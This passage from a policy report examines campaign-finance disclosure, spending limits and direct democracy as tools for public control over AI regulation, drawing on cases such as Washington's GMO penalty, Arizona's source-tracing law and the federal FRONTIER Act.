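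The association set up a separate account called "Defense of Brands". Member companies paid into it, and the association gave the money to the no campaign under its own name. In *State of Washington v. Grocery Manufacturers Association*, Chief Justice González (2022) quotes staff who wrote that this would "provide anonymity and eliminate state filing requirements for contributing members". The account raised more than $14 million, and $11 million of it went to the campaign. PepsiCo, Nestlé USA and Coca-Cola were among the association's members, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Campaign finance penalty believed to be largest in U.S. history*.

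The state sued in October 2013, and the association then registered as a political committee, 224 days late. Its executives testified that they had not meant to break the law, but the trial judge did not believe them.

The state proposed a penalty of $14.6 million, based largely on the amount concealed, and asked the judge to triple it to $43.9 million because the violation was intentional. The association later argued that a fine based on the number of days and violations could be at most $622,800. The judge set a base penalty of $6 million, since the association had no earlier violations and had cooperated once the case began, and then tripled it to $18 million.

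Washington's highest court upheld the fine by five votes to four, as KNKX's *Washington justices uphold $18 million fine in GMO-labeling case* (2022) reports. The US Constitution forbids fines that are grossly disproportional to the offense. González reasoned that a penalty based on the amount concealed was fair because the association had deliberately kept voters from learning who was trying to persuade them, which was more serious than a paperwork error.

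The association settled for $9 million, half of the $18 million penalty, with $6 million going to the state and $3 million to food charities. It also apologized to voters and dropped its appeal to the US Supreme Court. The settlement was smaller than the amount the association had concealed, and it came more than eight years after the association won the vote. A penalty of that size might be worth risking for an industry that expects a labeling law to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

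Secrecy probably did not decide the result, however. About 51.1% of Washington's voters rejected labeling, compared with 51.4% in California, where the companies had campaigned openly. The lawsuit had also revealed the donors' names shortly before election day, so Washington voters had some chance to learn them. The similar results suggest that naming the companies lost them few votes, although the states and campaigns differed in other ways.

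### Leading the Future's Delaware companies

The complaint against Leading the Future is about whom it paid. Its super PACs report their donors to the FEC, but two of them, American Mission and Think Big, have sent most of their money to two Delaware companies, which presumably pay other firms to do the work.

Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed the complaint in May. By then, the super PAC Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission, a super PAC funded by the same network of investors, had paid about 94% of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed on October 30, 2025. Each used a Nevada mail center as its address, and neither had a website. The only other client the group could find for them was a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funded.

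The companies supposedly provided an implausibly wide range of services. American Mission's reports list television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website work and even banking fees. In a June filing on advertisements about Representative Joseph Morelle of New York, Think Big (2026) reported paying Lantern $257,785 for digital advertising and $100,000 for television.

A committee may normally report a payment to a contractor without listing everyone the contractor hires. Campaign Legal Center argues that this does not apply when the contractor is only an extension of the committee. The dates, the addresses and the lack of other clients are good circumstantial evidence that these companies were extensions, but they don't prove it. The complaint covered about $10.5 million, but by late October the totals had reached $17.4 million for Summit Ridge and $21.3 million for Lantern,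 according to Bot Mutiny. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal.

Vendors' names can help identify donors. The Intercept (2026) reports that when an unknown group bought $5 million of advertisements in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, people online noticed that it used the same consulting firm as a super PAC affiliated with AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group. AIPAC denied paying for the advertisements. The match was only a clue, but voters would not have had it if the money had gone through a new company. Vendor reports can also show that a super PAC and a candidate use the same consultants, which may indicate illegal coordination.

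A ruling on the complaint may take a long time because in October the FEC lacked the quorum it needs to act. Even a full commission often deadlocks, since no party can hold more than three of its six seats. ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit* reported in 2024 that such divisions had blocked almost 30 investigations of Donald Trump's campaign that the agency's lawyers had recommended. One closed complaint alleged that his campaign had used companies to mask payments.

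### Naming donors in the advertisement and tracing their money

A 2017 California law requires a ballot committee's advertisements to name its three largest donors of $50,000 or more, so voters don't have to look them up in a report. In a 30-second television advertisement, the names must appear for at least five seconds on a black background that covers the bottom third of the screen. Since 2020, petition circulators have also had to show voters the top donors, so voters can learn who is funding a measure even if its sponsors use it as a bargaining threat and never take it to a vote.

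This rule is weak because the largest donor can be another committee with a pleasant name. A viewer who saw "Building a Better California", the main donor against the wealth tax, would still need to look up who funded it. In 2019, San Francisco began requiring advertisements to also name the two largest donors to any committee that is among the top three donors. A federal appeals court refused to block the San Francisco rule in 2023, and the US Supreme Court declined to take the case. California's own rule remains in force.

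Arizona's Voters' Right to Know Act, which 72% of voters approved in 2022, requires groups that buy campaign advertising to disclose the original source of the money. Suppose an AI company gives $10 million to a national nonprofit, which passes $8 million to an Arizona group for television advertisements against an initiative. An ordinary disclosure report would name only the nonprofit. Under the Arizona act, the group must report both the nonprofit and the company. If the company is one of the three largest original donors, its name must also appear in the advertisement.

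According to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), the act covers groups that spend more than $50,000 of other people's money on advertising in a statewide campaign, and it requires them to name donors of more than $5,000. A group must first tell donors that it may use their money for campaign advertising, then wait 21 days unless the donor agrees sooner. Donors who object can keep their money out of the campaign, so people who give to a charity for its other work don't have to be named as political donors.

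The court also pointed out an odd gap in the act, which makes a donor reveal where its money came from only if the group receiving it asks in writing, but doesn't expressly require the group to ask. A group that would rather not know could try to use this as an excuse. However, donors must keep records for five years and show them to the state's elections commission on request.

On June 29, 2026, the court ruled 4–3 that the act could stay in force. It rejected the claim that the act as a whole violated Arizona's guarantees of free speech and privacy. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the act violates the free speech of the particular groups and donors who sued because they fear retaliation. Legislative leaders are challenging the act separately in *Montenegro v. Fontes* (2026), in Maricopa County Superior Court.

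### Bans on foreign money

Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money on US elections, but in 2021 the FEC decided that this ban does not cover ballot measures. More than a dozen states have their own bans. California's dates from the 1990s and does not stop a foreign company's US subsidiary from contributing, as long as Americans make the decision.

The 2021 vote on the Quebec transmission line led Maine to ban foreign governments from spending on ballot measures, because the government of Quebec owns Hydro-Québec, one of the line's backers. The ban, which 86% of Maine voters approved in 2023, also covers any company in which a foreign government owns 5% or more. The state's two main electric utilities and others sued. A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, and an appeals court agreed in July 2025. The judges objected that the 5% rule would silence American companies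 because of what a minority shareholder might do.

Ohio's 2024 ban has done better in court. A judge blocked the part that covers foreign citizens who live permanently in the United States, but a different appeals court let the state enforce the whole ban while the case continued. The legally safest ban is probably a narrow one that applies to foreign governments and companies abroad but not to American companies with some foreign shareholders.

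Such a ban would do little to limit AI developers' spending, since the largest US developers are American companies. A rule like Maine's could affect a developer that had sold a stake of 5% or more to a foreign state investment fund, but the courts rejected that part of the rule.

### British caps, Swiss thresholds and Montana's plan

Britain limits what each campaigner can spend on referendums. In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the official campaign on each side could spend up to £7 million in the ten weeks before the vote. Other registered campaigners could spend up to £700,000 each, and political parties had limits based on their share of the vote in the previous general election. Britain also bans paid political advertising on television and radio, but gives the official campaigns free broadcasts and a free mailing.

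The official limit works out to about 15 pence per voter. At that rate, a campaign in California in 2020 could have spent roughly $4 million. The gig companies spent about 50 times as much on Proposition 22.

The 2016 referendum also shows how campaigns can get around a cap. Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, worked with a smaller group called BeLeave, which spent £675,000 on a digital advertising firm. In 2018 the Electoral Commission found that the two had followed a common plan, so BeLeave's spending counted toward Vote Leave's limit and put it almost £500,000 over. The commission fined Vote Leave £61,000, two years after Leave had won the vote by 52% to 48%.

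The cap also did not equalize spending between the two sides. Several groups campaigned on each side, and in total Remain spent about £19 million and lost to Leave, which spent about £13 million. The British case provides evidence about how to enforce a cap but almost none about how a cap affects the result, because a single national vote cannot show what would have happened without one.

Switzerland does not cap campaign spending, but since October 2022 anyone who spends more than 50,000 francs on a national vote has had to publish the campaign's income and name each donor who gave more than 15,000 francs. Campaigns file their budgets 45 days before the vote, early enough for journalists to use them. The rules also ban anonymous donations and money from abroad.

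Jaquet and colleagues studied Swiss votes that took place before these rules, so their results don't measure the effect of disclosure. A rough estimate, based on the average effect of spending they found, is that the government side would have lost about 1.2 percentage points if a cap had cut its average spending per canton from 41,000 francs to the challengers' 16,100. That would reverse only close votes, though the effect could be larger in California.

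American states once tried similar limits. By 1978, 18 states had banned or limited corporate contributions to ballot campaigns, according to Shockley (1985), in *Direct Democracy, Campaign Finance, and the Courts*. California voters had adopted a rule that neither side could spend more than $500,000 above what the other spent. These laws aimed at equality between the two sides, an aim the Supreme Court had rejected in *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case on candidate elections. The Court called restricting some people's speech to strengthen others' "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Shockley thought better evidence of money's influence might change the justices' minds. The evidence has improved since then, but the Court has moved further from limits.

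A campaign in Montana tried to avoid these precedents by relying on corporate law. States create corporations and define their powers, so the sponsors proposed that Montana stop granting corporations the power to spend money on politics. Under the proposal, companies from other states could do no more in Montana than local ones. The argument resembles Justice White's dissent in *Bellotti*.

The Montana Supreme Court kept the original version, a constitutional amendment, off the ballot in January 2026. It agreed with the attorney general that the proposal combined changes that voters had a right to vote on separately. A redrafted proposal can avoid that defect, but federal courts could still conclude that a state may not use its power over corporate charters to take away speech that the First Amendment protects. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down Montana's century-old ban on corporate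 election spending without hearing arguments.

### Whether voters use the information

The best-known evidence that they do comes from a California vote in November 1988 that seemed designed to confuse people. The ballot included five competing measures on car insurance. They contained more than 26,000 words, and insurers and trial lawyers spent $82 million on them, according to Kang's *Democratizing Direct Democracy*.

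For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left polling places in Los Angeles County. He asked how they had voted on ballot measures, what they knew about the measures' content, and whether they knew which ones the insurance industry supported. He could then compare well-informed voters with voters who knew little about the content, separating those who knew the industry's position from those who did not.

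Voters who knew little except the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed voters, while those who knew neither that position nor the content of the measures voted quite differently. Statewide, the only measure to pass was Proposition 103, which cut insurance rates. Consumer activists had sponsored it, and the industry opposed it.

Lupia's survey did not test a disclosure law. People who knew where the industry stood may also have followed politics more closely in ways that his questions missed, although he tried to account for such differences. These voters knew what the industry wanted, and many of them distrusted it, whereas a line at the bottom of an advertisement gives only a company's name. Viewers have to work out for themselves what the company wants and whether to trust it.

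Kang argues that governments should therefore put such information in front of voters instead of leaving it in a database. He compares it to a brand name, from which a shopper can learn a lot at a glance. In one of his examples, a 1980 California vote on rent control, more than three-quarters of voters chose the opposite of what they wanted because a yes vote was a vote to weaken rent control. Landlords had sponsored the initiative, and a tenant who saw that in an advertisement might have guessed what a yes vote meant.

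Experiments on candidate advertisements suggest that donors' names matter. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found in 2013 that people gave less weight to an outside group's attack on a candidate when they learned who was paying for it. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in 2015 that unknown groups' advertisements worked better than candidates' own, and that revealing the groups' donors reduced this advantage. Donors' names could matter more for ballot measures, which lack the party labels that guide voters in most candidate elections, but these experiments did not test that.

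In an experiment on a ballot measure, David Primo found that information from disclosure reports did almost nothing to help people work out where interest groups stood if they had access to other information about the campaign (*Information at the Margin*, 2013). The Institute for Justice, which opposes many disclosure laws in court, had published an earlier version of his research. Primo did not study how people voted, and voters may have no other information about an obscure measure. Still, his result suggests that a donor's name may repeat what people have already learned from newspapers and opponents.

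Real campaigns don't show a large effect either. California's top-funder rule applied to Proposition 22, so the gig companies had to put their names on their advertisements, and they won easily. Voters knew that Uber and Lyft were asking for the law and supported it anyway. The dialysis companies also won under the rule.

AI companies may have more to lose from disclosure. Bot Mutiny reports that in a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was helping. A rival super PAC that favors stricter regulation commissioned the poll, and people's predictions about their own behavior are unreliable. But even a tenth of that effect would matter in a close vote.

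A donor's name would have been most useful if OpenAI's December 2025 chatbot initiative and Common Sense Media's stricter one had both reached the ballot. As in 1988, voters would have faced long, similar-sounding proposals, and they could have seen from OpenAI's name which one the company preferred. A donor's name would be less useful, and could mislead, in a vote where AI developers disagree. A voter who distrusts all AI companies and sees that Anthropic is funding a safety initiative might vote against safeguards they want.

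### Privacy, harassment and free speech

Opponents of disclosure argue that it exposes people to retaliation. The groups challenging Arizona's law cited the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 as an example of a "retaliatory environment", according to the Arizona Capitol Times. Holtzman Vogel, the law firm that represents the groups, maintains in *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed* that people don't surrender their privacy by giving to causes they believe in.

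Disclosure can expose individual donors to retaliation. California publishes the names of people who give as little as $100. After the state's voters banned same-sex marriage with Proposition 8 in 2008, opponents published an online map of donors who had supported the ban. Some donors faced boycotts, and the artistic director of a Sacramento theater resigned over a $1,000 contribution.

Arizona's law deals with this partly through its $5,000 threshold. It also exempts donors if naming them would probably put them or their families at serious risk of physical harm, but the exemption does not protect donors from boycotts or losing their jobs. Campaign Legal Center's *In a Victory for Voters, Arizona Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 211* emphasizes that the challengers can now try to prove that the law would cause them serious harm. Justice Antonin Scalia was blunter in a 2010 case on the names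 of people who sign petitions, writing that making people take political stands in public "fosters civic courage, without which democracy is doomed".

Companies have a much weaker claim to protection from harassment, and even *Bellotti* let states require companies to name themselves in advertisements. The food companies feared angry customers, but customers are free to stop buying a product because they dislike the maker's politics.

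The free speech objection is broader, since donors who fear exposure may give nothing. Raymond La Raja found in a 2014 experiment that people gave less, or nothing, to avoid having their names published, especially if they lived among people who disagreed with them. Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer studied actual donations in state elections from 2000 to 2008 and estimated that fewer than one donor per candidate stopped giving when states made donors more visible. Both results concern gifts to candidates, and together they suggest that disclosure deters some small donors, but too few to weaken most campaigns.

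The legal risk to disclosure laws comes from *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. The Court found that the state was collecting far more information than it needed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the decision when it urged Washington's court to reconsider the state's campaign finance law in the grocery case. But California had collected the names to police charity fraud, not to inform voters. A disclosure law is easier to defend if it covers only large donors and money that groups spend on campaigns.

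### Which rules have the best support

The ranking below combines evidence that a rule affects votes with its chance of surviving in US courts.

| Rule | Evidence of an effect on votes | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Largest donors named in advertisements | Moderate: Lupia's survey and the candidate experiments, against Primo's result | Strong: California's rule is in force, and San Francisco's stricter one survived an appeal |
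| 2. Tracing money to its original source | Indirect: it puts the real donor's name in the advertisement | Fairly strong: Arizona's law survived in 2026, with one free speech claim still open |
| 3. Public reports of donors | Weak unless journalists or opponents use them | Very strong: Washington's law and its $18 million penalty survived |
| 4. Bans on foreign money | No direct evidence | Mixed: courts blocked Maine's ban but let Ohio enforce its own |
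| 5. Spending caps | Indirect: spending changes votes, but nobody has isolated a cap's effect | Lawful in Britain; US precedents rule them out |
| 6. Removing companies' power to spend | No direct evidence | Untested in theory; Montana's court stopped the original proposal |

A country free to choose any of these rules might put caps first, because they reduce the spending itself and the evidence that spending affects votes is better than the evidence on disclosure. In the United States, the strongest combination is California's prominent notice with Arizona's tracing. Tracing the money keeps the notice from naming only a front group, and the notice informs the many voters who would not read a report on where the money came from.

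Enforcement must come before the vote to inform voters. Washington's lawsuit led to the disclosure of the food companies' names just before the 2013 election, but the $18 million penalty came years after the vote. A state that wants voters to know who is funding a campaign on AI rules would gain more from a regulator that can get a court order within days than from a larger fine.

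## Whether direct votes give the public more control over AI

It is unclear whether direct votes give the public more control over AI than electing legislators does. There is reasonable evidence that states with initiatives follow majority opinion more often than other states, and that companies do worse with voters than with legislators. But none of this evidence comes from AI policy, and Congress can override what a state's voters decide.

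### The argument for direct votes

A company can lobby a legislator in private, contribute to a campaign or give a relative a job. None of these methods works on several million voters, as Matsusaka argues in *Direct Democracy and Ballot Measures* (2025). He heads the Initiative & Referendum Institute, an educational group, and thinks more governments should adopt direct votes. In the last days before the final vote on Adam's Law, California's 2026 chatbot law, the legislature narrowed families' right to sue under it. Nobody could have changed an initiative's text that way after it was certified.

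Initiatives also get around a governor's veto. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety and liability for the largest AI models, and the stricter chatbot bill of 2025.

Another argument for direct votes is that elections bundle issues together. A voter who dislikes a legislator's position on AI may agree with that legislator about everything else. In the survey that ranked AI 29th among 39 issues, few people seemed likely to change their vote over it. An initiative lets voters overrule legislators on AI alone.

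Matsusaka's *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (2024) provides evidence that elections give voters only loose control over single issues. He took 32 state laws that citizens had challenged by veto referendum and compared 4,094 legislators' votes on them with the later referendum vote in each legislator's district. Legislators had sided with their district's majority 66% of the time. When their ideology conflicted with their district's majority view, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. Legislators in competitive seats were no more likely to side with their district than those in safe ones. Voters repealed 18 of the 32 laws.

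Someone had thought each of these laws worth challenging, so legislators probably match public opinion more often on ordinary laws. The results also complicate the argument about lobbying, because lobbyists have less room to change legislators' votes if legislators mostly vote according to their ideology. But lobbyists may still change the text of a bill before the vote, which this study could not detect.

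Finally, legislators may write different laws because they fear a hostile initiative. Matsusaka cites anecdotes and some statistical evidence for this. In California's chatbot dispute, the threat of a vote seems to have influenced OpenAI more than it influenced legislators. Companies can also threaten to put measures on the ballot.

### Whether initiative states follow majority opinion

*Popular Control of Public Policy* (Matsusaka 2010) compared state policy with majority opinion on ten questions with two possible answers, such as whether to allow the death penalty. It used surveys to estimate which answer the majority preferred in each of the 50 states. State policy matched the majority's preference in 59% of the 500 cases, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

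Policy matched majority opinion in 63.9% of cases in states that allow ballot initiatives and 54.1% in other states. Adjusting for the size of the majority, education, region, how judges keep their jobs and several other factors widened the gap to between 17.6 and 19.4 percentage points.

The kind of initiative may matter. States that allowed initiatives only for ordinary statutes matched the majority 55% of the time, barely more than states with no initiatives. States that allowed them for both statutes and constitutional amendments matched it 66% of the time. Few states allow only one kind, and the differences between these groups could be due to chance. If the differences are real, initiatives give voters more control when legislators can't easily undo them, but that also makes bad initiatives hard to fix.

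Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips used a similar method in 2009 and found no significant effect of initiatives. Matsusaka suspects they found none because they adjusted for whether a state limits legislators' terms. Most states with term limits adopted them by initiative, so the adjustment could have removed part of the effect they were trying to measure. When Matsusaka made the same adjustment, his own estimate fell by about a quarter.

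His explanation is plausible, but a good part of the initiative's apparent effect comes from term limits, one of his ten issues. Some of the effect remains without them. Legislators have a personal reason to oppose limits on their own careers but no such reason to oppose testing AI models, so initiatives may have less effect on AI policy than his average suggests.

Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin had earlier found that public opinion predicted policy no better in states that allow ballot initiatives than in states that don't. Matsusaka objected that a correlation cannot show how close policy is to what people want. For example, the more liberal of two states could have the higher tax rate even if voters in both wanted much lower taxes. Hagen and his colleagues defended their approach in 2001, according to notes on adambrown.info, and the two sides never agreed on a method.

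The issues Matsusaka studied were mostly social, such as abortion and same-sex marriage, and many people already had firm opinions on them. Fewer people have an opinion on how to audit an AI developer. Also, a policy's match with majority opinion shows only that the majority got its way, not that the policy worked.

### Whether companies gain more than citizens

Gerber's "populist paradox" is the possibility that a tool meant for ordinary citizens serves wealthy interests instead. Her conclusion was largely reassuring, because business groups could block initiatives but had trouble passing them.

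The finding that business money does little to pass a measure is only partly reassuring for AI, because an industry that likes existing law often only needs to block changes. Later research on strategic spending also weakened that finding. But a defeated initiative leaves the legislature free to act, whereas a successful one like Proposition 22 can restrict what it does.

In *Is Direct Democracy Good or Bad for Corporations and Unions?* (2023), Matsusaka classified every state-level initiative from 1904 to 2021 and found more against business than in favor of it. According to ProMarket, an earlier version of the research found that only 19% of the initiatives would have benefited industry, and only 2% both benefited industry and passed.

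Matsusaka also found that California business groups opposed initiatives more often than they supported them from 2000 to 2020. On election days, shares in companies that had contributed to campaigns did unusually well when initiatives failed and unusually badly when they passed. If companies were routinely buying profitable laws through initiatives, the pattern should have been the reverse.

This is better evidence than Gerber's because it doesn't require estimating the effect of each dollar of advertising. But a count gives Proposition 22 the same weight as an initiative that affected hardly anyone. Election-day share prices also don't reflect gains from deals made months earlier, such as the ban on local soda taxes that the drinks industry won by withdrawing its initiative.

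Wealthy interests also influence legislatures, so the question is whether they have more influence there or in direct votes. Lupia and Matsusaka concluded in 2004 that money gives narrow interests no greater advantage in direct votes "than they already enjoy in the legislature" (quoted in Jaquet and colleagues).

Legislators' behavior suggests that initiatives constrain them. In *Direct Democracy Backsliding, 1955–2024*, Matsusaka (2025) found that legislatures proposed an average of 2.2 constitutional amendments to restrict direct democracy per two-year election cycle, four times as many as they proposed to expand it. Some restrictions, such as requiring more than a bare majority to change a constitution, have a principled basis. Even so, a group planning an AI initiative for 2028 can't assume that today's rules will still apply.

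### Cost, technical wording and outdated laws

A statewide petition costs at least $8 million in California, more than most groups can raise without a rich supporter. Local petitions, which may need only a few thousand signatures, are the main exception.

Matsusaka suggests limited public funding when one side of a campaign has no money, so that voters hear at least some argument from each side. He cites Britain's 2016 referendum as a model. This money would help a poorly funded group answer an AI company's advertisements, but it would not pay for a petition. Rules that require signatures from many parts of a state make petitions more expensive. Matsusaka considers these rules unnecessary because a measure still has to win a statewide majority.

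A yes-or-no vote is also a crude way to decide technical rules. Defenders of direct democracy reply that voters can follow groups they trust. In Matsusaka's example, someone who cares about forests doesn't need to read a "Forest Preservation Initiative" if the Sierra Club, an environmental group whose lawyers can read it, has taken a position. Lupia's survey of the 1988 insurance vote supports this argument.

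Endorsements might have been less helpful on AI. If OpenAI and Common Sense Media had taken their joint initiative to voters, a parent who trusted Common Sense Media would have voted yes. But other child safety groups thought the initiative's definition of harm was too narrow, and voters would have needed to hear from them too.

Initiatives can become outdated, especially if amending them requires a supermajority. A sponsor can reduce this problem by stating a goal in the initiative, such as independent testing of dangerous models, and letting an agency set and revise the technical standards. But the agency could weaken the standards under pressure from companies, so the initiative would need to set some minimum requirements.

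Another solution, used in Switzerland, is to send initiatives to the government and parliament before the vote. Jaquet and colleagues explain that these bodies may respond with a counterproposal. Voters can then consider a version that legislators have had time to correct.

### Child safety, liability, model testing and data centers

Americans generally want more AI regulation. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. A Pew Research Center report that year found that 58% worried more about regulation not going far enough, while 21% worried more about it going too far.

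Support for a particular law depends much more on how pollsters describe it. In 2024, polls for the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found large majorities for SB 1047. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, mentioned fines on small startups in its question and found more people against the bill than for it. A ballot campaign would expose voters to both descriptions for months. Matsusaka warns in his 2024 paper that early polls on ballot measures predict the final vote poorly.

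Child safety is probably the easiest of the four subjects for voters. They can judge whether a chatbot should flirt with a 14-year-old or whether a family should be able to sue, though they are less able to judge how accurate an age check must be. Child safety groups would fund a measure with strict rules, and OpenAI or Meta might fund a milder rival instead of openly opposing protections for children. Common Sense Media said its polling found broad support for stronger protections, although Californians were almost evenly split on whether they worried about their own families.

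Voters can decide whether a developer should be liable when its product injures someone, but it is harder for them to settle details such as what an injured person must prove and whether following accepted safety practices should be a defense. The AI Policy Institute's polls have found large majorities for holding AI companies liable. Trial lawyers would have a financial reason to support such an initiative, and their 2026 fight with Uber showed that they can raise about as much as a large company. Developers would probably fund the opposition and warn of higher prices or lost services. This could be the most evenly funded of the four fights, though both sides might prefer a private settlement like Uber's.

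Licensing and testing of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, is the most technical subject. Voters could reasonably decide whether an outside body should test these models before release and whether the state may block one that fails. They should not have to choose the tests or the amount of computing power that triggers them. In the Gallup survey, 72% thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety, but the SB 1047 polls suggest that a campaign about startups and lost jobs could quickly reduce that support. The investors behind Leading the Future would probably oppose the initiative. Public First's donors could fund the other side, and Anthropic has said it wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic's support would help pay for the campaign but would also let opponents portray the initiative as one company's attack on its competitors.

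Voters had sided against data centers in 46 of 49 local measures by December 1, 2026. Residents are well placed to weigh noise, land use and tax revenue in their own town, but they have less reason to consider where else the data center might go or what the regional electricity grid needs. Developers and building trades unions have an interest in paying for campaigns in favor of data centers, and residents can often organize the opposition cheaply. In a national exit poll, 76% of respondents opposed a new data center in their community, which suggests that more towns would vote the same way.

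### What Congress could override

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, including an initiative that passed with 80% of the vote.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law preempting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes other methods the administration has tried. President Trump's December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted.

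EPIC, a privacy group that opposes preemption, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law this way. EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute. A federal regulation can override one only if Congress gave the agency the authority to do so. A policy statement has less legal force than a regulation.

Federal pressure can still change a state law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC said the new law had lost many of the original's safety and testing requirements. If voters had put the original rules in the state constitution, the legislature could not have replaced them on its own, but the state would have had to defend them in court and might have lost.

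In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have moved toward narrower preemption. Their June 2026 draft would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the ban also covers a state's political subdivisions, so a city's voters could not impose such obligations either.

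The bill would affect the four subjects differently. It explicitly exempts protections for minors, and its ban doesn't cover where companies build data centers. Generally applicable laws, including ordinary negligence rules, would also survive, but a new liability rule for frontier developers might not. An initiative requiring outside audits of frontier models would be the most likely to be blocked. In return, the bill would let the federal government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Californians could no longer write their own testing rules, but the federal power would protect people in every state, few of whom have such protection now.

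The bill went to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unless Congress passes it, it will expire in early January, when Democrats take control of the House. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in place. A strict initiative on testing could survive under this approach, while a developer would gain little from sponsoring a weak one. Courts would probably have to decide which state rules were more protective, which could be difficult if a state required fewer audits than federal law but imposed larger fines.

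### Citizens' panels before the vote

Oregon has tried to inform voters better while leaving the decision to them. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, which officially began in 2010, about two dozen voters, randomly selected to resemble the state's population, spend several days questioning both campaigns and independent experts. The panel then writes a one-page statement of its findings and the main arguments, which the state prints in the voters' pamphlet.

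The statements seem to inform their readers. In survey experiments, Kristinn Már and John Gastil (2020) found that reading one made voters' factual beliefs more accurate, even when the facts were inconvenient for their own side. An experiment during the first reviews found that reading the panel's statement on Measure 73, a 2010 initiative on longer prison sentences, made people much less likely to support it.

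But many voters never read the statements, and the panels don't control the results. Of the 24 panelists who reviewed Measure 73, 21 opposed it, but it passed with 57% of the vote. The other panel that year narrowly favored a medical marijuana dispensary initiative, which lost.

The closest parallel to an AI initiative is Oregon's 2014 vote on labeling genetically modified food, a technical proposal that large companies paid to defeat. The citizen panel opposed the measure 11 to 9, and it lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. The panel's statement could easily have changed that many votes, but so could almost anything else in the campaign. Because the panel was so closely divided, a slightly different group of citizens might have reached the opposite conclusion.

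A citizens' assembly can also help decide what goes on the ballot. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalizing the country's abortion law, and 66% of voters approved the change in 2018. In 2024, however, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care that originated in another assembly. The government had changed the assembly's wording, so the defeats don't show that voters rejected its advice.

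A review panel for an AI initiative would be most useful for checking definitions and exceptions that campaigns leave out of their advertisements. A panel reviewing the OpenAI and Common Sense Media initiative could have told every voter that the measure's definition of "severe harm" excluded emotional distress. Panelists would need experts who did not work for AI companies, and the review would need secure funding. Oregon's program has relied on private donations, which would be a serious weakness if the donors had a stake in AI.
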